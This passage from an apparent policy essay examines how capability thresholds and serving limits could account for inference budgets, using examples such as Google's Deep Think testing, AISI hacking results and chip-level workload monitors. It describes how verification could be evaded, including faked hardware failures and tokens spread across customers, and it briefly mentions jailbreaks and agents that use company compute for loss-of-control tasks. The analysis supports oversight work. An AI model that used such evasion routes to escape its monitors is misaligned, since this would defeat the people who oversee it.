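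Google's answer is known only second-hand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement. It then said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them soon. This is hard to reconcile with the rule Google had described three months earlier, which called for a further assessment after a material increase in performance.

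Brown thought the critics had missed the larger problem, which was the missing measurement of the base model, Gemini 3 Pro. He replied that anyone willing to build a scaffold and spend more on inference could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's. He thought companies should measure what a model can do when someone spends, for example, $1,000 on a task with a good scaffold. If Google had published such results for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably not have changed the safety picture much.

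Mowshowitz agreed only in part. He argued that Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro before release with the kind of scaffold outsiders could build, and that if Google's own scaffold was better, it needed separate tests. He added that much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to do it, so a product that lets anyone spend $1,000 on a question makes misuse easier, even if experts could already do the same. A capability curve for the base model would not show this effect unless the testers' scaffold was as good as the product.

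The upgraded Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released shortly afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the jump from 31.1% came from the new model, and Deep Think added 7.5 points. Brown's argument that more inference explained the jump therefore did not fit this release well. Calvin's complaint looks stronger, because subscribers could use a substantially better model before Google had published any safety results for it.

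The Gemini 3.1 Pro card finally included tests of Deep Think. Google reported that the model had not reached a dangerous level in any domain. In cybersecurity, the card says the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, "accounting for inference costs". Like cost per success, this comparison measures value for money, not the most the mode can achieve. Google also reported that results at high levels of inference did not suggest greater ability.

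The card gives no token counts, costs or scores for the cyber comparison, so readers cannot tell what "high levels of inference" means. The choice of tasks could also explain the lack of a gain. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's cyber benchmark and none of 13 in the second. If Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on similar challenges, most were probably too easy or too hard to show a modest improvement.

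### How far Brown's criticism holds

Brown, who had previously noted that most company safety frameworks date from about 2023, argued in June 2026 that they often ignore inference compute. This is too broad for the current documents. Google DeepMind's framework mentions inference compute, OpenAI's calls for testing at its most capable settings, and the EU's Code of Practice lists inference compute as a consideration both for testing and for updating reports. But none of the three sets a minimum budget or requires a curve, and Google's published cyber result lacks the numbers an outsider would need to judge whether the test went far enough. Brown's criticism is therefore stronger when applied to what companies measure and publish. It also applies to his employer, OpenAI, whose Critical threshold has no budget attached.

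### OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity

A more recent proposal could make thresholds even less sensitive to inference. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed a limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other evaluations.

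Perplexity reflects improvements in data and algorithms that a cap on training FLOP misses. But a model's perplexity is the same whether a user later spends a thousand tokens on a task or a billion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The other evaluations would have to account for inference. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because those come from the company's internal code.

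## Ways to write an inference budget into a capability threshold

If a threshold names an ability but no inference budget, testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A tester with ten attempts can miss a rare success that an attacker with thousands of attempts can count on. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether the threshold applies at the tester's budget or the attacker's.

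One objection is that none of this needs fixing, because the trained model still limits what extra inference or a better scaffold can achieve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, respond in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They grant that many of the best-known demonstrations of such gains used models at or near the frontier, but argue that cheap gains after training let more people reach a given dangerous ability, even if the highest attainable ability stays the same.

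### A threshold at a named budget

The most direct way is to include the budget in the threshold's definition. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), does this for hacking. A model crosses the threshold if a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science student, "spending 3 months and $1m in compute", has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

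The wording is imprecise because "substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%, and the study criticises the company for giving no probabilities. A million dollars is far more than testers spend on a task. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so that budget would pay for nearly 12,000 attacks on AISI's simulated corporate network, where AISI ran ten per model. Noam Brown's suggestion of $1,000 per task is easier to apply. Spending that once on each of 100 tasks would cost $100,000 per model.

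If a threshold sets a single inference budget, tests can miss capabilities that need slightly more tokens. A model that fails a task with 50 million tokens and succeeds with 60 million would fall below the threshold if tested at 50 million, and a developer who knows the budget has little reason to test at larger ones. AISI argues that policymakers need estimates of the ceiling on a model's ability instead of scores at one fixed budget.

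A named budget creates a cutoff, but today's rules have one too, and only the developer knows where it is. Naming the budget at least lets two labs run the same test and compare results, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice cannot do if each picks its own. Drafters can also set the budget well above what the people they worry about are likely to spend.

### Whose budget

Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of a model in a given time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies this question to test design for open-weight models. Testers first describe the attacker, including skill, money and time, and then derive the test from that. For an attacker with basic skills, they might try only jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. For an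 expert, they would add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds. The paper recommends registering these choices in advance. Otherwise, a developer could look at the capability curve and then choose an attacker whose budget is too small to reach the threshold.

No single attacker can represent all the others. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #28* reports an argument from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that a model which greatly helps a lone attacker may be useless to a state weapons programme, and vice versa. McFadyen and colleagues make a related point about capability curves, whose low end shows how accessible an ability is to people with little money and whose high end shows what well-funded groups could do. A threshold for biological weapons therefore probably needs at least two budgets, with different tasks for each.

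States are the hardest case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, and that they cannot tell how far short they fall because state capabilities are classified. States also have resources that money does not buy, such as undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. A test at a state's token budget, without the state's data and experts, gives only a lower bound on what the state could do with the model.

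The right choice depends on what the threshold is for. When a company decides whether to add safeguards, a well-funded criminal group is usually the more useful reference, because refusals and account checks can stop such a group, whereas a state may be able to steal the weights or train its own model. In an agreement between states, each side fears the others, so the threshold has to assume a state's budget, which Brown puts at $10 million or more for a single task.

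Another option is to use the budget available to the model itself. CSIS describes dangerous-capability tests as measuring what a model can enable an actor to accomplish or, in some cases, what the model can accomplish for itself. An agent running inside the company that built it doesn't pay for inference, so its budget is whatever the company's systems allow it to use. A criminal's budget could be far too low for a loss-of-control threshold.

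### Tokens or money, for each attempt or in total

Setting the budget in tokens makes tests repeatable, because a limit of 50 million tokens means the same next year even if prices change. But people count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. In long agent runs, where output may be about 3% of all tokens, confusing the two would change the budget about thirtyfold. Limits on steps or hours are worse, because a tester has to run the agent to find out how many tokens they allow.

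Tokens of different models also have very different prices. The $85 that buys 100 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.6 buys about 7 billion of DeepSeek V4-Pro. A threshold in dollars accounts for this and describes an attacker's limits better than one in tokens. But developers set the prices, so a company could make a model look safer at $1,000 per task by charging more for it. Someone running an open-weight model on their own chips also pays no list price. A workable rule would state the budget in dollars and convert it to tokens on the day of the test, at the lowest price available to the attacker in question.

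The result can depend on whether the budget covers one attempt or all of them. If a model succeeds in 30% of its runs with 50 million tokens each, it would solve between 30% and 51% of tasks at least once when given two runs per task. The share is 30% if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 51% if it has the same 30% chance on every task. The model would therefore fall below a 40% threshold for a single attempt, but could cross a 40% threshold for a total of 100 million tokens.

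A total inference budget is closer to what an attacker faces than a limit on each run, and testers should be free to split it between long and short runs however works best. But if a failed attempt would reveal the attack, the right measure is success on a single attempt.

### A capability curve with a forecast

A threshold can also apply to a model's whole capability curve, which Brown thinks evaluations should report. Testers measure success at several inference budgets, extrapolate to the budget of the actor they are worried about, and compare the upper end of the forecast with the threshold.

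Suppose a rule requires safeguards once a model solves 40% of a set of hard hacking tasks. For illustration, take the figures from AISI, which wrote that a model showing 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. If prices then fall tenfold, the money that bought 50 million tokens buys 500 million. At the same rate, those 3.3 extra doublings add about 18 points, which brings the model to about 48% and over the threshold.

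| Situation | Tokens per attempt | Success | Against a threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 2 million | 5% | Below by 35 points |
| Large test | 50 million | 30% | Below by 10 points |
| Forecast, 3.6 times the large test | 181 million | 40% | At the threshold |
| Forecast, after prices fall tenfold | 500 million | 48% | Above by 8 points |

The forecasts in the last two rows rely on the line staying straight beyond the budgets anyone has measured. AISI reports that the latest models still scored higher on its narrow hacking tasks at budgets above 100 million tokens, but 500 million is well outside that range. If the line flattened at 50 million, both forecasts would be 30% and the model would never cross the threshold.

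AISI's runs cost up to $60 for 50 million tokens. At that rate, the 181 million tokens needed to reach the threshold cost about $220, so anyone willing to pay 3.6 times as much can reach it on the day of release. For this particular model, that is a bigger threat than a tenfold price fall, since models already on sale hardly get cheaper.

The forecast needs a margin of error. If the tester made 355 runs, as AISI did for each model, chance alone puts the forecast for 500 million tokens anywhere between about 40% and 56%. The upper end of the forecast reaches 40% at about 90 million tokens. With only 60 runs, the upper end is already above 40% at the tested 50 million. A rule that compares the upper end with the threshold therefore gives developers a reason to test more, because fewer runs raise the upper end.

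This calculation accounts for luck in sampling but not for the possibility that the curve has a different shape. Goemans and colleagues write that safety decisions can hardly rely on forecasting yet. They consider it most promising for inference, where scaling laws are emerging, and less so for scaffolds, where a new technique can shift the whole curve. A regulator could allow for this by having a forecast above the threshold trigger a larger test instead of a ban. In the example, the developer would next run the hardest tasks at 200 million tokens, which costs about four times as much per run as its earlier test.

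### A safety margin below the threshold

A rule with a margin sets the line that triggers action far enough below the dangerous level to cover the gains users might get from more inference. It doesn't require a forecast for each model. In the example, covering a tenfold rise in inference takes 18 percentage points, so the line drops from 40% to 22%. The model scored 30% at 50 million tokens, so it would need safeguards at release.

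METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers who are still behind the leading models, uses this design. Developers compare their model's scores on cheap-to-run public benchmarks with limits set well below the scores of human experts and the strongest models of the time. A developer whose model exceeds a limit must run the more thorough tests. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

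A margin can cause false alarms. If the curve in the example flattened at 50 million tokens, the margin would have triggered safeguards on a model that could never reach 40%. METR's template reduces this problem because crossing the lower line leads to closer testing, and only that testing can lead to a halt. The margin needed also depends on the slope, which differs between tasks and rises with newer models, so a margin based on last year's models will probably be too small.

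### What a margin does to a training cap

A training cap has no second stage, since a run above it is illegal. Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds should allow for the gains from inference, but does not say how much. His exchange rates allow a rough calculation, again as an illustration.

Suppose negotiators want no user to get more capability than a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gives at ordinary inference budgets, and expect users to raise inference a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs). If 1.4 OOMs of inference replace one OOM of training, that increase replaces 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43 OOMs of training, so the training cap has to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²²·⁵⁷, or 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 1.16, the rate that follows from his own token counts, the cap has to fall by 1.72 OOMs, to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

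| Users raise inference by | Cap at 1.4 | Cap at 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times (AISI's smaller to its larger hacking budget) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²² |
| 100 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 100,000 times (Brown's $100 test to his $10 million state) | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows why a cap cannot cover a state's budget by this method. A single H100 chip performs the 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations in that row in about three days, and no inspector could watch every such chip. The row is too pessimistic for many tasks, however, because the gains from inference plateau. If inference can replace at most one order of magnitude of training on ordinary language tasks, as Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, a cap of 10²³ is low enough for those tasks at any inference budget. For reasoning tasks, where they estimated two orders of magnitude, the cap would be 10²².

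Even the cap in the middle row would restrict developers considerably. Ruiloba Portilla gives the training compute of OpenAI's two open models as 5.49 × 10²³ FLOP for gpt-oss-20b and 4.94 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. A cap of 10²⁴ would allow only the smaller model, and a cap of 3.7 × 10²² would forbid that one too. Its training used 15 times the lower cap, or 29 times the cap at the 1.16 rate. If better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year, developers would need about two and a half to three years of progress to train an equally good model legally.

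Most of the loss would fall on people who never raise their inference budget. They would get a weaker model at ordinary budgets, and recovering the lost quality would take about a hundred times the tokens. Because the smaller model does less computation per token, total computation might rise only about twentyfold, but that is still too much for everyday questions.

The lower cap would also fit badly into MIRI's draft agreement. The draft requires approval for runs from 10²² FLOP, so only runs between 10²² and 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would be allowed with approval. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model would be higher than the limit on training a new one. The draft also exempts existing models, many of them trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so attackers would still have better options than new models trained under the stricter cap.

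All of these figures rest on exchange rates from exam-style questions. The 1.4 comes from comparing models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but the calculation applies it to much smaller models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a global pause mechanism, suggests using capability tests to correct such errors over time by recalibrating the compute threshold. It argues that the tests cannot trigger a pause on their own, because they miss unknown dangers. It also recommends letting regulators revise the threshold quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. Testers who recalibrate the threshold using small inference budgets would set it too high.

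### Results that expire

A test result can also have an expiry date. METR's template calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, to catch better ways of using models after training, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model tested. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt further development until it can.

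If a fourfold increase in training compute requires a new test, so should using five to seven times the tested inference budget, because the two are roughly equivalent at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates. In the illustrative hacking example, even a test at that point would come too late, because the model reaches 40% at 3.6 times the tested budget. A regulator could instead use the curve to set a limit and declare the result valid only for budgets up to 90 million tokens, where the upper end of the forecast meets the threshold.

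A change in price is a poor trigger for re-assessing an unchanged model, since its price hardly moves. A better scaffold is more likely to make a test result out of date. Goemans and colleagues cite an inference technique, recursive self-aggregation, that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. They suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for such techniques and re-assess released models when one appears. But a developer then has to decide whether a technique is important enough to justify a new evaluation, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't. Re-assessing on a fixed date removes that decision.

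The most serious difficulty is that a second test can find a danger nobody can undo. A company that serves the model from its own computers can add safeguards or restrict access, but one that has published the weights can only warn defenders if a test six months later goes badly. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely on the margin and the forecast before release.

Testers are also short of time, and retesting every six months would add every older model to their queue. They can shorten the queue by retesting only models whose forecasts came close to the threshold, and only on the tasks those models failed.

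### Ord's two-part line

Toby Ord objected that a threshold that counts inference would have to apply to uses instead of models, but he also suggested a version that still applies to models. It would cover models pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models above a smaller amount, such as 10²⁴, if post-training has taught them to benefit from long inference.

The two numbers differ by a factor of 100. At the exchange rates above, that gap covers users who raise inference by a factor of about 200 to 600. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, uses the same two numbers to illustrate how far inference might make up for training.

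Ord himself said that the repair would add complexity and leave fewer bright lines. It has also become less useful since he wrote in February 2025. Reasoning models were a new kind of product then, but developers now train most leading models to reason at length. The lower number would therefore apply to nearly everyone, and the two-part threshold would in practice be a single threshold at 10²⁴, which covers DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b but misses gpt-oss-20b.

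A model can also easily be changed to meet the condition after release. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the extra training that lets a model use long inference can take very little data and compute. A developer could release a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and none of this extra training, and somebody else could add it later. Neither part of the line would cover the model at release. One answer is to base the condition on a measurement instead of on how the developer trained the model. The lower number would apply if success rises by more than a set number of points for each tenfold increase in tokens. That would catch a model already able to use long inference, but still miss one that somebody upgrades later.

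Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prefer a single score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which has the same form as Ord's rule of thumb. If the inference term is each customer's usage, the score varies by customer, which was Ord's original objection. If regulators set the inference term to one reference budget for all models, the term is a constant and the rule is just a lower training-compute threshold, as in the cap example above.

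### What a rival state could dispute

A company can apply any of these designs to itself, and a national regulator can settle disputes by order. But two states that distrust each other have to agree on every measurement, and each has a reason to argue that its own models are below the threshold.

| Design | What someone has to measure | How it fails | How easily a rival state could dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
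| Named budget | Success at one budget with a fixed setup | The ability appears just above the budget | Moderately, over tasks and scaffold; more easily if the budget is in dollars |
| Curve with forecast | Success at several budgets, over many runs | The curve bends or steepens beyond the tests | Easily, by fitting another shape |
| Margin below a capability threshold | Success at one budget, plus a typical slope | Harmless models trigger it, or newer models outgrow it | Moderately, mostly while negotiating its size |
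| Margin in a training cap | Training FLOP | The exchange rate differs by task, and existing models escape | With difficulty once both have signed |
| Expiring result | A date, or evidence of a better scaffold | The ability arrives before the next test | With difficulty for a date, easily for a scaffold |
| Ord's two-part line | Training FLOP and the kind of post-training | Somebody adds the post-training later | Easily, over what counts as training for long inference |

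A rival state can't rerun AISI's private hacking tasks, so it has to take the results of these capability tests on trust, a problem that FLOP counts avoid. Sharing the tasks would let the state check the results, but also let it prepare its own models for the test. Hard attack tasks with solutions are also useful to attackers.

Choices that look technical, such as whether the model is told that an answer was wrong, can also decide a test's outcome. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions helped models much less without that feedback, so a state that wanted a lower score for its model could make a reasonable case for withholding feedback.

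For an agreement between rivals, a training cap with a margin and fixed retest dates would therefore probably cause fewer disputes than a rule based on curves, even though curves describe the danger better. Governments would argue about the size of the margin once, before signing, but they could dispute a forecast for every new model. Recalibrating the cap would bring back part of that argument, because governments would have to justify the new number with capability tests.

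## Limits on the budget at the time of use and whether they can be checked

A rule could forbid a company to serve a model with a larger inference budget than the testers used, or permit larger budgets only for users the company has vetted. Such a rule would be an alternative to forecasting what the model could do at budgets nobody has tested. The company could raise the limit after each new test at a larger budget.

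The illustrative model solved 30% of hard hacking tasks at 50 million tokens and was forecast to reach a 40% threshold at 181 million. The developer could release it at once with a serving limit of 50 million tokens per task, test it at 100 million while customers use it, and raise the limit to 100 million if the model still scores below 40%. Nobody would have to trust the forecast, because the next test would reveal an error before customers had the larger budget.

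OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps somewhat like these. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a small group, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, would get the model's full hacking abilities first, and that OpenAI would monitor how the model performed with them before giving more people access. These steps widen the group of users but don't address the number of tokens per task.

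### Ord's objection and the reply to it

Toby Ord's objection to counting inference applies to a serving limit. In the Forethought essay, he wrote that training-compute thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A regulator can examine an object once, before release, but uses happen millions of times a day, mostly in private. A request to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a firm the network's owner has hired to test it.

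His later GovAI version drops that sentence and suggests that regulators rely more on evaluations that assume large inference budgets. But it also warns that inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so more companies can supply it, and rules that make computing providers check their customers become less effective.

AI companies already control how their models are used, and they did so much more in 2026 than before. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gave security defenders special access to its models. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI gave users with higher levels of verification more powerful abilities, while Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public in June. Axios' *Anthropic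 and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about hacking and biology and passes those users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

These controls can make a large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of sensitive hacking requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to approved users, completed 95% of them, while the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

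Larger budgets could weaken such controls too. If the 1.5% comes from a few requests that always get through, repeating a request gains nothing. But if every request has a 1.5% chance on each try, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is about 78%. OpenAI's figure is consistent with either case. A provider might well notice the repeated requests, though, and suspend the account.

None of these controls counts tokens. OpenAI's access table for Daybreak, its programme for security teams, lists which models each tier of users may run and whether those models refuse less often. Providers do cap how many tokens an account can use per minute, but mainly to share out capacity. A cap of a million tokens a minute would still allow about 1.4 billion a day.

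The reply is therefore a partial answer to Ord. Companies have shown that they can restrict use by who is asking and what they ask for, but they have not shown that they can restrict it by how much is spent on a task. A serving limit would still spare the regulator much of the work he feared, because the regulator would clear a particular model for a particular budget and the company serving it would be responsible for its own customers.

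### What a provider can observe

Whether the company could do this depends on what it sees of its customers' work. The table compares the company with the other parties who might have to report on inference budgets.

| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe, or need not report |
|---|---|---|
| Company serving a closed model | Tokens per account, and usually the text | How a customer combines answers, or uses other companies' models |
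| Person running open weights | Everything about their own use | Need not report any of it |
| Inspector under an agreement | Chips, power, network traffic and declared workloads | Which tokens belong to which task |

A provider bills for tokens, so it knows exactly how many each account has used, but it usually cannot tell where one task ends and the next begins. The scaffold that runs an agent is often on the customer's computers, and the provider receives a stream of separate calls. A thousand calls from one account might be one long attack, or a thousand customers of a travel website asking about flights.

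The text of the calls helps with checking a budget if the provider keeps it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for safety. It would be hard to connect work done months apart using only this text. Some customers cannot hand over their data, so Anthropic is building a system that runs automated monitoring on text stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

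A limit on each run would have some effect even if customers could start unlimited runs, because many short runs cannot finish a task that needs a long one. But an agent can continue from a summary of its earlier steps, as the agents in AISI's and Irregular's tests did, and a customer's scaffold can save that summary between sessions. To enforce a limit per task, the provider would have to recognise which sessions are part of the same task.

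Limits on each account are much easier to enforce, but they are a poor way to limit the tokens used on one dangerous task. Suppose a software company has 200 engineers who each use 50 million tokens a week through a shared account. The account needs 10 billion tokens a week, and anyone who controlled it could use them all on one task. If the model was tested with a budget of 50 million tokens, that would be 200 times the tested budget. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block the engineers' normal use.

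Customers who resell a model inside their own products make the problem worse, because one account then covers many people the provider doesn't know. OpenAI does not let organisations with trusted access for hacking work extend that access to outside customers or to products built on the model. People can also open several accounts or use several providers. Identity checks make it harder to open several accounts, and according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, both tiers of Daybreak require them, along with extra account security, continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement. But no provider can see what its customers do with a competitor's model.

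### What an inspector can check

A domestic regulator could demand a company's logs and punish it for false ones. Under an agreement between rivals, inspectors would have to check the logs against something the operator cannot fake. Researchers made quick progress on such checks in 2025 and 2026, though mostly for a different purpose. Agreements such as MIRI's draft restrict training and allow inference, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to distinguish the two.

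The researchers used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine types of chip and 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it caught the best-disguised kind of training only about 43% of the time. The method also needs hardware that stops the operator from faking the readings, which the researchers assumed but did not build.

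An inspector can avoid that assumption by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. Disguising training as inference slowed training by 28% to 69%.

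In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current while it did the declared work, and the monitor then flagged any current that looked different. Over a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

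The monitor's weak point is the initial recording used to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. All his results come from one chip running a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre, but its power traces come from a mathematical model instead of measurements.

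These methods would not enforce a serving limit even if they worked perfectly, because they rely on traces that training leaves, such as the moment when a chip updates the model's weights. A larger inference budget leaves no such trace. A chip that works on one attack for a week and a chip that answers homework questions for a week are both doing inference.

### Checking the tokens themselves

Inspectors could also check what a data centre computed by rerunning a sample of it. This used to be difficult because the same model can give slightly different numerical results depending on the chip and how many requests it processes together. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are almost entirely predictable. With the hardware, software and settings held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except with a few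 methods of compressing a model's numbers.

He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip, including a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. The operator has to record its hardware, software, model and the number of requests in each batch. An inspector could then confirm that the declared model produced a given output and that the batch contained no extra work. *DiFR* (2025) describes a looser test with the same aim, which checks whether outputs differ from a rerun by more than normal numerical noise.

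Rerunning a sample is useful only if the operator has declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable into and out of a data centre. It would compute hashes (short fingerprints) of all traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later pick some of them, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

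The researchers have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-centre link, but existing network equipment already does similar processing at that speed. They expect a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months.

The design monitors what crosses the boundary of the data centre, so it could miss a long run inside that ends in a very short answer. This gap matters especially for large inference budgets. The researchers estimate that an operator of 200,000 chips could leak about a thousand bits a day just by faking hardware failures. That is about 150 characters, enough for a password. They leave the detection of hidden work inside the data centre to other methods.

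Rerunning also verifies only the computation, not who requested it. If an operator's log spreads the tokens of one long attack across many unrelated customers, every rerun will still match, because only the customer names are false. A company regulated in its own country risks prosecution if someone checks the names, but a government running its own model writes the customer list itself and doesn't face that risk.

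### Adding up the total

Inspectors could try to account for a data centre's whole capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version of this for training, in which a data centre would verify most of its work and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Even for training, the paper calls this argument non-trivial and says verification will probably be difficult overall.

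The argument fails for inference on a single task because the run uses so little compute. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large cluster writes 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a run of a billion tokens takes at most about 140 chip-hours, even if reading a token takes as much chip time as writing one. That is 0.003% of the 4.8 million chip-hours that a cluster of 200,000 chips has in a day. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take about 270,000 chip-hours, roughly 2,000 times as much as the inference run.

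Inspectors who can count chips can set a ceiling on total serving compute. That would limit how many tasks a country can run, but not how much compute it can use on a single task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would issue verifiable receipts for each piece of work, including the use of finished models. If built, these chips could show how much computing went into a declared result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the field has no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute, and that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

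### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later limit on the inference budget can bind the people who download them. Before release, testers therefore have to assume the largest budget anyone might plausibly use in the years the weights remain in circulation.

An attacker's token budget grows even if the attacker has no more money to spend. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same money buys about six times as many tokens after five years. A test that covers what an attacker could buy with $1 million on the day of release would need to cover about six times as many tokens to remain valid for five years.

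Inspectors could not find most of the hardware that people might use to run such models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites and other methods can usually detect an undisguised facility with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still work when development is spread over small clusters.

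Heavy inference needs far fewer than a hundred chips. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could process a billion tokens in about nine hours if they ran many attempts in parallel. A single run of a billion tokens would take days, because each step depends on the one before.

In the Forethought essay, Ord expected open weights to become less dangerous if strong performance required heavy inference, because anyone who downloaded the model would still have to pay for that inference. This argument holds for someone who wants to run a model at scale but, as he acknowledged in the GovAI version, not for someone with only a few important tasks.

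Price matters too, and for hacking it is already low. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, so a thousand dollars would buy about 840 attempts. Limited ability, rather than price, held that model back on the simulated network.

Cost is a better protection when an ability appears only at thousands or millions of dollars per task. Rich actors would get it first, and defenders might have some time to prepare before others could afford it. But defenders could use that time only if they knew about the ability, and a state that discovered it would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so a public test at a large budget may be their only warning.

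A developer that intends to publish weights can still get some of the benefit of a serving limit by offering the model only through its own service for a few months. Testers could test larger budgets while customers used the model under the limit. Users of open models would wait longer for the weights, and rivals might release theirs in the meantime. The testers of Kimi K3 had almost no time for such testing, since they published their assessment only days before the planned release of its weights.

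### The cost to researchers and security teams

A serving limit would most restrict people with good reasons to use large budgets. A ceiling of 50 million tokens per task could have prevented Astra's more expensive Erdős proofs and the billion-token software work on MirrorCode, neither of which was dangerous.

Applying the limit only to dangerous subjects would avoid most of that loss. Anthropic already sorts requests by subject when Fable 5 redirects questions about hacking and biology, and a provider could count only the tokens in those categories. The sorting makes mistakes, however. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's newest safeguards for hacking block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, but it does not give the share they still block.

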